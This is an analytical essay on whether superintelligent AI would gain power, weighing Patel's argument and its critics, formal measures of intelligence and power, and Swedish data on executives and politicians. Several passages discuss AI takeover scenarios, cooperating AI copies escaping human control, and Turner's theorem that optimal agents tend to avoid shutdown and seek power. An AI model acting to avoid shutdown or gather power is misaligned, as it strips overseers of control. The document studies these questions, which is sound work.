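# Power, intelligence and the meaning of superintelligence

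## What the question is and the terms it needs

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far beyond human ability across almost all domains. Most of the leading AI companies have publicly said they are trying to build it, according to Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). People who worry about such a system usually assume that it would be powerful as well as intelligent, and could get its way even if humanity objected. Whether it would have that power depends partly on how intelligence relates to power in people, organisations and markets, where there is already evidence to examine.

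In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is. He defined it as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a common definition in AI research. The other person replied that, by this definition, the most intelligent person in the world is Donald Trump, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel then applied the definition to historical figures and found that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

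### Patel's argument

The counterexample works because a dictator scores extremely well on the obvious measure of an ability to achieve goals, which is how many goals a person achieves and how varied they are. Stalin could move an army, a factory or a whole population by giving an order, and hardly anyone could stop him. Patel grants that today's rulers are competent and clever. But he writes that when imagining ASI, "you don't think of Trump, but more so", so something must be wrong with the definition.

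Defining intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts and with mentally rotating shapes, avoids ranking Stalin first. But the most powerful people don't rank first under this definition either. Patel guesses that this kind of intelligence may correlate with extreme power even less than height does. The physicists, as he puts it, are not running the world. The claim that intelligence brings power is therefore nearly empty under the broad definition, and under the narrow one it needs evidence that a quick look at the world's leaders doesn't provide.

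Patel then offers his own account of where power comes from. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy (a board game of alliances and betrayals) have misled people, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get a lot of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Richard Trevithick is the opposite case. He invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, in an unmarked pauper's grave, yet Britain had a great many people like him, and Patel thinks that helped it to build an empire. (Patel also cites a stronger link between test scores and success for nations than for individuals.)

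His conclusion about AI is more modest than the title of his essay suggests. He says only that AI systems are getting smarter by training on specific valuable tasks, such as coding, and that this kind of improvement is not strongly correlated with power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI to outthink them. The essay relies on illustrations and has no data on what training does to a system's ability to gain power, so the claim is a plausible guess about the training methods of early 2026.

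### The terms

Much of the puzzle comes from ignoring where people start. A strong club player will usually beat a grandmaster who starts without a queen. Nobody concludes that the club player is better at chess, because everyone can see that the queen is missing. It is much harder to see which rulers and inventors started at a disadvantage.

An *agent* is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Its *position* is the resources, authority, allies and options it has before it chooses. Its *power* is the range of outcomes it can bring about from that position. Its *intelligence*, as a working definition, is how well its choices serve its goals across many situations, with the starting position held fixed. The definition covers many situations because a single success could be luck, and the formula for universal intelligence specifies exactly how to average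 across them.

With position held fixed, Patel's first definition no longer automatically ranks Stalin first. To compare him with Trevithick, you would have to ask how each would have done in the other's position, and then in many other positions. But Stalin was a cobbler's son from Georgia, and the position he held in 1937 was partly the result of choices he had made in the 1920s. If the comparison starts early enough, some of his position therefore counts as evidence of skill. It is hard to say how much, because many ambitious revolutionaries started from similar places and only one came to rule the Soviet state. With a single winner, it is very difficult to tell skill from luck.

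*General cognitive ability*, or g, is what intelligence tests measure in people. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, explained that people who do well on maths, spelling or memory problems tend to do better on the other kinds too. The correlation is substantial but far from perfect. The factor that these scores share is g. It summarises how human scores correlate, and a machine's abilities may not correlate in the same way.

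*Capability* is what a system can do on a stated task or set of tasks. It can be uneven across tasks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous problems in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

*Judgement* is the accuracy of an agent's beliefs and decisions, including how well it uses advice and corrects its errors. It needs its own term because people can be very successful while being wrong about a lot. In *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men*, Leslie (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk, who asserted in a live interview that America was behind the overthrow of Ukraine's government in 2014. Leslie calls this a myth that a quick check would have exposed, and argues that Musk's mind suits profitable action better than accuracy, so that carefully weighing evidence would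 only have hindered him in building his companies. This is one writer's interpretation of one man, but if it is right, a habit that makes someone's beliefs less accurate can also make him richer, and his success can't be used to measure his judgement.

### Replies to Patel

In a comment on Patel's essay, Lucas Klein asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Klein argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, desire for power and tolerance for risk also matter. Klein's argument is statistically sound. If getting to the top takes five traits, the person at the top will rarely have the most of any one of them, even when all five matter a lot.

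Klein's two questions test different things. About 98 per cent of people have an IQ above 70. If nobody with a score of 70 could become president, then becoming president requires some minimum intelligence, but that doesn't show whether more intelligence keeps helping above the minimum. The question about the ten extra points addresses this. Its answer is much less obvious, but it matters more for superintelligence, which would be far above any minimum.

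Deepika Yadav, another commenter, objected that Patel treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical ability, when power often depends on a wider set of abilities. Bourgon made a similar point a week after the essay came out, when Greenberg raised the objection that the smartest people don't run things. Bourgon said that some people mean book-smarts by "intelligence", but that AI research aimed from the beginning to get computers to do the thinking that humans do, which includes persuasion. In humans, charisma may have little to do with a talent for novel proofs, but Bourgon sees no reason why that has to hold for machines. Greenberg suggested that it might not, because if developers can train a system on any task for which they have data, teaching it persuasion looks a lot like teaching it to solve IQ problems. Bourgon also thinks that people with a lot of general ability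 can apply it to their own weaknesses, and has seen awkward people become more charismatic by working at it.

This answer seems right about skills, and Patel had already partly conceded it when he allowed that a digital mind could have Trump's skills. But the more "intelligence" is defined to include whatever helps people win, the closer "intelligence brings power" comes to being true by definition, and the problem with Stalin returns. Intelligence and power are still distinct, because part of a ruler's power isn't a skill. An AI could have all of Trump's talents and still have no legal right to give the army an order. It would have to win that authority or find a way to do without it.

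An unnamed reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay thought an AI might well manage this. Among humans, the relevant talents usually belong to different people. A genius physicist may be an idiot about social matters, and Trump, in this reader's view, has authority but little sense of what physics and technology could let him do with it. One AI could have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Lucas Klein made the related point that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). Klein accepts that groups of AIs, rather than one genius, will outcompete humans, and thinks this should reassure nobody. Both commenters assume that the copies would go on cooperating, and neither gives an example of this happening.

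### Three questions

Patel and his critics are partly talking past each other, because there are three questions here and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Do intelligence and power mean different things?
2. Do they go together in fact?
3. Would a large enough lead in one produce the other?

Trevithick had plenty of intelligence but very little power. One clear case like his is enough to show that the two concepts differ, because the question is about what the words mean.

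Finding out whether intelligence and power actually go together takes data on many people or organisations, because a single case can't show it. The remark that "the physicists are not running the world" is weak evidence on this question, since most physicists have presumably never tried to run it.

Whether a large lead in intelligence produces power is even harder to answer, because humans differ fairly little from one another and data on them may not apply to much larger gaps. Bourgon says that even "Einstein, but for everything" undersells the gap he has in mind, which he compares to the gap between an average human and a mouse or an ant. Intelligence could have a very strong effect on power across a gap that large, even if the two are only weakly correlated among humans. It also might not, and nobody has data on competition for political power across such a gap. Causation could also run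 from power to intelligence, since a ruler can hire clever advisers, or can become so powerful that nobody dares to correct him.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from the computer security term for getting access rights that nobody granted you. It starts from a rough rule that in most situations an agent's power grows at a rate equal to the power it already has, or dP/dt ≈ P. Growth is then exponential, so an agent that starts with twice as much power as another keeps twice as much, and the absolute gap between them widens. Intelligence does not appear in the equation. But the post suggests that a big enough lead in intelligence over the other players could break the rule and allow sudden jumps, as when a superintelligence invents nanotechnology and covers the planet with solar panels. Its author admits to not being sure that any individual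 in history has made so drastic a jump.

Humans as a species did make such an escalation, and chimpanzees ended up in zoos. But *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out that chimpanzees, unlike humans, had no "keyholder power", the power of whoever controls access to a gated asset. As people gate more of the world's assets, escalation may get harder. The post adds that world leaders know keyholder power better than almost anyone, which might explain why it is hard to persuade them that superintelligence could cause extinction.

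Sceptics also take a shortcut, which *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* caricatures as listing some things a much smarter human couldn't do alone, or some bottlenecks, and concluding that superintelligent AI won't be very different from today's AI. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* makes a serious case about bottlenecks. It argues that growth depends on building real objects, and that a machine that designs a better mousetrap still can't fabricate one. That is a fair point about a machine on its own, but human designers mostly don't fabricate their mousetraps either. They pay someone who has a factory, so a lot depends on whether anyone would accept payment from the machine.

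### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

Many arguments that AI could take over move from "more intelligent" to "in control", sometimes within a sentence. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said there is a reasonable chance that within a year AI systems will be "much better than humans at almost everything", and that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He supports the step from intelligence to control with a concrete scenario, but his estimate depends on that step being correct.

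Bourgon argues the same way, using an analogy. Europeans arrived by boat with guns, and it didn't matter how many spears the people on the shore had. Bourgon thinks a superintelligence would probably give whoever had it a similarly decisive advantage over everyone else. The analogy is good evidence that better weapons bring power, but weaker evidence that intelligence does, because the sailors didn't need to be any cleverer than the people they shot. They started from a better position because they had guns that other people had invented. For the analogy to carry over, a superintelligence would have to invent its own equivalent of guns and get it built.

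The opposing camp has made its case for some time. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes a villain with a fiendish intellect who can act only through accomplices, and calls predictions of an AI apocalypse a "classic egghead blunder" about the power of raw intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

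Patel has since come to expect superintelligence much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it would take most of a decade. This prediction is consistent with what he wrote in May, because the best experts in every field presumably include experts in politics, most of whom have never held office.

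The answer changes what there is to guard against. If a large enough lead in intelligence produces control, the capability itself is dangerous and the system's job matters little. If control comes mainly from position, more depends on what people hand over, such as bank accounts, passwords and the authority to give orders. A mediocre system with all of these could then do more harm than a brilliant one with none. The two dangers can combine if a system is clever enough to talk people into granting it that access or authority.

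## Formal theory: measuring intelligence and power separately

The working definition of intelligence, with the starting position held fixed, has a mathematical version that is nearly twenty years old. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Patel rejected a nearly identical definition because it ranked Stalin first. But Legg and Hutter turned theirs into a formula that averages an agent's performance across many environments, and a single career is not enough to calculate that average.

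### The universal intelligence formula

In the formula, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

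The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the chance of each observation and reward after any history. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
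- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.
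- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single number for the agent.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests implicitly rely on this rule too. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, even though a polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

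An agent's starting position is part of the environment, so growing up as a cobbler's son in Georgia and taking over a functioning Soviet state are different environments. Every agent gets a score in both. Stalin's career is therefore evidence about only one term in an infinite sum, and fairly weak evidence even about that term, because V is an expected value and his career is a single sample.

Some environments add the same amount to every agent's score, so they can't be used to tell agents apart. Legg and Hutter describe one that is very complex but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. A dictator whose every order succeeds would be in something like this environment. His results would be excellent, but we couldn't use them to judge how well he chooses.

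The paper also gives an example where the intelligent choice is fatal. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you answer yes, you get the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible person says yes every time, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, whether or not they succeed. They add that if intelligence were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, which is the same problem as the Stalin one.

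An agent that excels at only one thing doesn't get a high score either. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very high V in the chess environment and a low one nearly everywhere else. A crude learning program that remembers which actions worked in the past would outrank it. This approach fits well with the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence. He called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The other parts of that ability include authority and resources, which a ruler has and an inventor often lacks.

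### Weaknesses of the formula

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because its weights depend on K, which no program can work out in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. A practical test would generate random programs, run the agent in each one and weight the results by program length. That might work for software, but nobody can put a person such as Stalin through ten thousand random environments. The formula therefore defines how people would have to be compared, but it doesn't provide an actual comparison.

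The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At each step it considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. AIXI isn't computable either, so nobody can build it. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of agent as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

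Even AIXI would lose to many ordinary systems on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better in our environment because they start with a lot of knowledge about it, and that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car driven by AIXI. A high average over all environments therefore doesn't guarantee success in any one of them. This matters for power because people have only ever fought over power in one environment.

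I think the choice of reference computer is a worse problem than incomputability. K is the length of the shortest program on a particular machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-authored, showed that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on some machines, and that for any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The construction gives short programs to environments that punish every departure from the favoured policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the more general point that, for any given set of weights, the agent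 with the top score is the one that chooses optimally if those weights are right.

Some critics would drop the weighting and keep the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. This position seems reasonable, because the answer to the Stalin objection requires only that the range of environments be wide and the same for every agent. The exact weights matter when each of two agents beats the other in some environments, as a chess machine and a generalist do. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment scores at least as high under any weights.

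### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) draws on a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. This sounds like the definition of intelligence, but the formal measures differ. Universal intelligence measures how well one agent does across many environments, whereas Turner's measure takes one position and averages how well a perfect agent could do from there over many possible goals.

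The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and what happens next depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A goal is a reward function R, which attaches a number to every state. The power of a state s is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here V(R, s) is the highest expected reward that any policy could collect from state s onwards. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state. The factor in front converts the total into roughly a reward per step. The user chooses the distribution of goals to average over.

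If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The measure assumes that any agent in a state plays perfectly, so the state's power doesn't depend on which agent is there.

Turner and colleagues then proved several theorems about which positions optimal agents prefer. If one state offers a copy of every option another offers, plus others, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Under similar conditions, actions that keep options open are optimal for most reward functions.

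The paper also shows that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given terminal state. Being switched off is usually a terminal state, so the optimal policy for most goals avoids it. The paper's example is Pac-Man. If you keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the scoring with an arbitrary reward function, dying straight away is usually still a bad idea, because Pac-Man can reach so many other states by staying alive.

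These theorems fall well short of proving that intelligent machines will grab power, although people often read them that way. They cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but real tasks are often only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also count all shuffles of the rewards equally, which isn't how developers choose reward functions. The paper says explicitly that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, although its authors expect the main conclusions to generalise.

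The definition of power doesn't guarantee that optimal agents prefer the more powerful of two positions. In one small environment from the paper, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of the goals, because the extra option to the north is usually a detour.

For this report, the theorems' biggest gap is that they concern wanting power rather than getting it. An agent in these models can move to a better position without having to take it from another agent. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

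Assuming a perfect occupant implies that you have, in a sense, the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. The paper discusses this in an appendix. To deal with it, Turner and colleagues also define power for an agent that follows the best policy it knows of. They give an example with two rooms. The first has two outcomes that are both easy to find. The second has three, but two of them are each behind a single action among an astronomical number. Which room gives an agent more power depends on whether it has found those hidden actions. With uniform rewards, a perfect agent gets 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second, while an agent that hasn't found them gets 2/3 and 1/2.

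### A worked example

A small made-up example shows both measures side by side. Each option leads to an outcome whose value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One position offers two options and another offers eight. A perfect chooser inspects every option and takes the best. A limited chooser can inspect at most three and takes the best of those. A blind chooser picks at random.

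The best of n such numbers is on average n/(n + 1). (The chance that all n are below x is x^n, and integrating 1 − x^n from 0 to 1 gives this result.) The rest is arithmetic:

| Chooser | Two options | Eight options | Average over both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2/3 | 8/9 | 7/9 |
| Limited | 2/3 | 3/4 | 17/24 |
| Blind | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the perfect chooser is in the position with two options and the limited chooser is in the one with eight, the limited chooser gets 3/4 on average and the perfect one gets 2/3. In a single contest, the limited chooser has a 3/5 chance of doing better, because it gets the best of three draws and the perfect chooser gets the best of two. Someone who judged them by one result each would therefore usually mistake the limited chooser for the better one.

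Averaging each chooser's scores over both positions corrects the mistake. The perfect chooser averages 7/9 (about 0.78) and the limited one 17/24 (about 0.71). Universal intelligence is the same kind of average, taken over infinitely many environments instead of two. The equal weights matter little here, because the perfect chooser scores at least as high as the limited one in both positions. The top row gives the power of the two positions in Turner's sense, 2/3 and 8/9, regardless of who occupies them.

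In the table, the perfect and limited choosers do equally well with two options, because both can inspect two. The perfect chooser does better only with eight. Moving from two options to eight is worth 2/9 to the perfect chooser, 1/12 to the limited one and nothing to the blind one. Intelligence and power are separate quantities here, but each is worth more when there is more of the other. If real positions are like this, people in jobs with few options will look more alike in ability than they are.

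### Optimisation power in bits

A rival measure drops the average over positions and looks at what an agent actually brings about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List all the possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference. Work out what fraction of them are at least as good, by that order, as the outcome that happened. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the agent hit:

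optimisation power = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and an agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 of them. This measure has an advantage over universal intelligence because it needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a reward scale, so in principle it can be used to compare agents with completely different goals.

But this measure doesn't separate the agent from its position. With two options, the perfect chooser takes the better one. Half of the outcomes are at least that good, so it scores 1 bit. With eight options, it takes the best one. Only one in eight outcomes is that good, so it scores 3 bits. The chooser follows the same rule both times, and its score triples only because it has more options. The limited chooser averages about 2.1 bits with eight options, which is about twice the perfect chooser's score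 with two.

The gap narrows but doesn't close if the comparison uses one common pool of outcomes that contains every value between 0 and 1. The perfect chooser then averages about 2.2 bits with two options and 3.9 with eight. The limited chooser with eight options averages about 2.6 bits, which is still more than the perfect chooser gets with two.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that it wasn't yet clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't directly equate intelligence with bits in any one domain, and his post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A commenter on his earlier post, *Optimization*, had said that they might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island they would build a litter, or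 maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes, since a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science to build. I find this convincing about power plants, but it means that the bits belong to the economy, and we still don't know the engineer's share of them.

A later variation, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, helps a little. It sets up the problem with a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. On this baseline, a ruler whose affairs would go well without him would earn few bits, but he would still get full credit for moving an army with one sentence.

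Yudkowsky's own remedy, in *Optimization*, was to divide optimisation power by the resources used. He could therefore call evolution stupid, even though it had built butterflies and human engineers hadn't, because it had taken billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Hanson objected that simply dividing made little sense. He wanted a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to all its inputs and features, to show how the output changes when a single input changes.

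In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by resources was "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the minds may not be equally well designed. In the worked example, if the options count as the resource, division makes the perfect chooser look worse in the better position, where it scores 3/8 of a bit per option, compared with 1/2 in the other.

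Yudkowsky suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This holds position fixed, so a measure that began with raw results ends up close to universal intelligence. The table above is also a tiny production function whose inputs are the chooser and the position. Hanson's objection seems right to me, and it makes the separation of intelligence from power more defensible than dividing did.

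Legg and Hutter did not want resource limits in the definition of intelligence. They called the idea "either superfluous, or wrong", arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their argument is reasonable for rats, but it is less clear how to treat a machine whose owner can double its computing power by buying more chips. In their formula the extra chips make the agent more intelligent, while on Yudkowsky's account they are a resource that a fair comparison should equalise. The line between agent and position runs roughly around the skull for a person, but someone has to decide where to draw it for a machine.

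### Efficiency at learning

An agent may also have started with its knowledge. To account for this, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what was built in), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knew. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become very skilled at any number of tasks while hardly being able to generalise.

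*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed at which a system picks up a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors it needed. The original formulation gives these terms exact values using algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that K comes from.

Applied to a ruler, Chollet's measure would discount political skill that came from thirty years in politics. It would instead assess how quickly he had learned that skill and how well he would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. The measure also changes the comparison between AIXI and the ordinary self-driving car system. The car system is more skilled because its engineers built in knowledge of roads, but Chollet's fraction puts that knowledge in the denominator, which lowers its score.

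This definition may capture only one part of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, likes it very much but doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure a talent for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Someone who learns slowly but has learned a great deal may also choose far better than a quick beginner, so predicting who will make the better decisions tomorrow requires measuring skill, however it was acquired.

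*A Matter of Time* (2026) stretches the definition in another direction, to cover living things. It takes the competence gained, divides by the total cost in data, energy, development and time, and multiplies by a term for how well the system keeps itself viable while it learns:

VCSA = average viability × competence gained / (data cost + energy cost + development cost + time cost)

VCSA stands for viability-corrected skill acquisition. Adding up the costs requires a common unit, a problem Hanson would recognise. The viability term also makes the measure depend on position again, because an animal with a large store of food, or a firm with a large bank balance, can survive many bad decisions.

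### When good choices win better positions

The worked example kept the positions fixed, but real agents can move between them. Legg and Hutter give a simple case with a playground slide. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much bigger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever, while one that looks two steps ahead makes the better choice and climbs to the top, which is a better position. Over those two steps, it earns more than five times as much as it would have by resting.

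The same thing can happen in the table. Suppose both choosers start with two options and play seven rounds, with fresh values each round. Either can move permanently to the eight-option position by sitting out the first round. The perfect chooser can expect about 4.7 points if it stays and 5.3 if it moves. The limited chooser can also expect about 4.7 if it stays, but only 4.5 if it moves, because it can't make much use of the extra options. So the perfect chooser moves and the limited one stays. An observer who arrives in round two will find the more intelligent agent in the more powerful position.

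Universal intelligence fixes only an agent's starting position, so it counts these later gains in full as part of the agent's performance. This is the right way to treat a career like Stalin's, but it also means we can't use formal theory to determine how closely intelligence and power should be correlated in a population.

In the seven-round game, intelligence and power correspond perfectly. But if the game lasts three rounds, neither chooser moves up, and if it lasts twenty, both do, so their positions don't show who chooses better. The same is true if the eight-option position goes to whoever was born in it. And if that position has room for only one, the perfect chooser may have to displace an occupant who can use some of those eight options to keep it out.

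## Population data: how strongly intelligence predicts high position

For decades, psychologists have studied a modest version of the link between intelligence and power by testing people's general cognitive ability and recording who leads. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The two measures therefore share about 4% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

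That figure is probably too low, because many leaders have already been selected for ability, and the people who weren't selected are missing from the data. This problem is called range restriction. Correcting for it raised the estimated correlation to 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Judge and his co-authors still concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

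Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests. One likely reason is that people assume whoever is in charge is clever. The link between intelligence and leadership also depended on how stressed and how directive the leader was, which fits the theory that a leader's intelligence helps a group mainly when the leader is calm enough to think and tells people what to do.

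Intelligence doesn't stand out from other traits in this literature. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) noted that personality traits correlated with leadership effectiveness at 0.16 to 0.24, about as strongly as intelligence did. Earlier meta-analyses had studied one trait at a time, so nobody knew whether the effects were independent. "Leadership" in these studies can mean running a platoon or being the person a discussion group listens to, which is very different from the power Patel had in mind.

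### Swedish chief executives

Swedish records include men in much higher positions. For decades the military tested nearly every Swedish man at about 18, before he had a career that could affect his score. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results for 1.27 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to company registers. About 26,000 of these men ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

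The cognitive test had four parts: inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, technical comprehension and a spatial test that involved folding metal. A psychologist also interviewed each conscript and scored his noncognitive ability, which covered traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Both scores ran from 1 to 9. The table gives the published averages as standard deviations above the average man.

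| Group | Cognitive ability | Spatial part only | Noncognitive ability | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of small companies | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Heads of large companies | 1.04 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Physicians | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Only 148 men ran a large company, defined here as one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median of these men scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test, which is good but not extraordinary. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. On average, physicians scored higher than these executives, and engineers scored about the same.

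Adams and colleagues combined all three traits, using the weights that best predicted who became a chief executive, and more than 60,000 men still scored higher than the median head of a large company. Those working as lower-level corporate managers outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. It's hard to believe that so few of these managers wanted the top job, even if most of the 60,000 didn't.

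The data also help with Lucas Klein's questions about a minimum IQ for presidents and the value of ten extra points. None of the 148 scored in the bottom three bands of the cognitive test, which correspond to an IQ below about 89 and contain a fifth of all men. So there does seem to be something like a minimum for running a large company. It is much less strict for small ones, since roughly 90 of their heads scored in the lowest band, below an IQ of about 74. (Some of them may just have had a bad day at the test.)

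A man's chance of being a chief executive in a given year was about 1.1%. Among men with equal noncognitive ability and height, having ten more IQ points was associated with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of that chance. The regression can't show that higher IQ caused the increase.

Once someone becomes a chief executive, their position has a large effect on their pay. Company size and controls for the year together account for 39% of the variation in chief executives' pay, while the three traits and the same controls account for 9%. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men in the study outside the elite professions, and adjusting for the traits reduced this only to 9.7 times.

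Men who ran family firms they had founded averaged only about a third of a standard deviation above other men in cognitive ability, which suggests that self-made power need not reflect exceptional intelligence. Heirs who ran family firms scored almost the same as founders, and chief executives of non-family companies scored higher than both. Most of these family firms were small, however, and the figures include only a few founders of the kind who become famous.

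### Politicians

Political office is another kind of power. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked the conscription tests to Swedish election records from 1982 to 2010, which listed more than 200,000 candidates. They had test scores only for men born between 1951 and 1980. On the nine-point scale, these men averaged 5.1, unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84.

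Even here, the scores don't track power perfectly. Swedish members of parliament score higher than mayors, though people commonly see a mayor's job as more influential than an ordinary seat in parliament, at least in cities and mid-sized towns. Mayors are responsible for schools, child care and care for the elderly. In figures for 2011, doctors and academic economists scored higher than both groups, which fits Patel's remark about the physicists.

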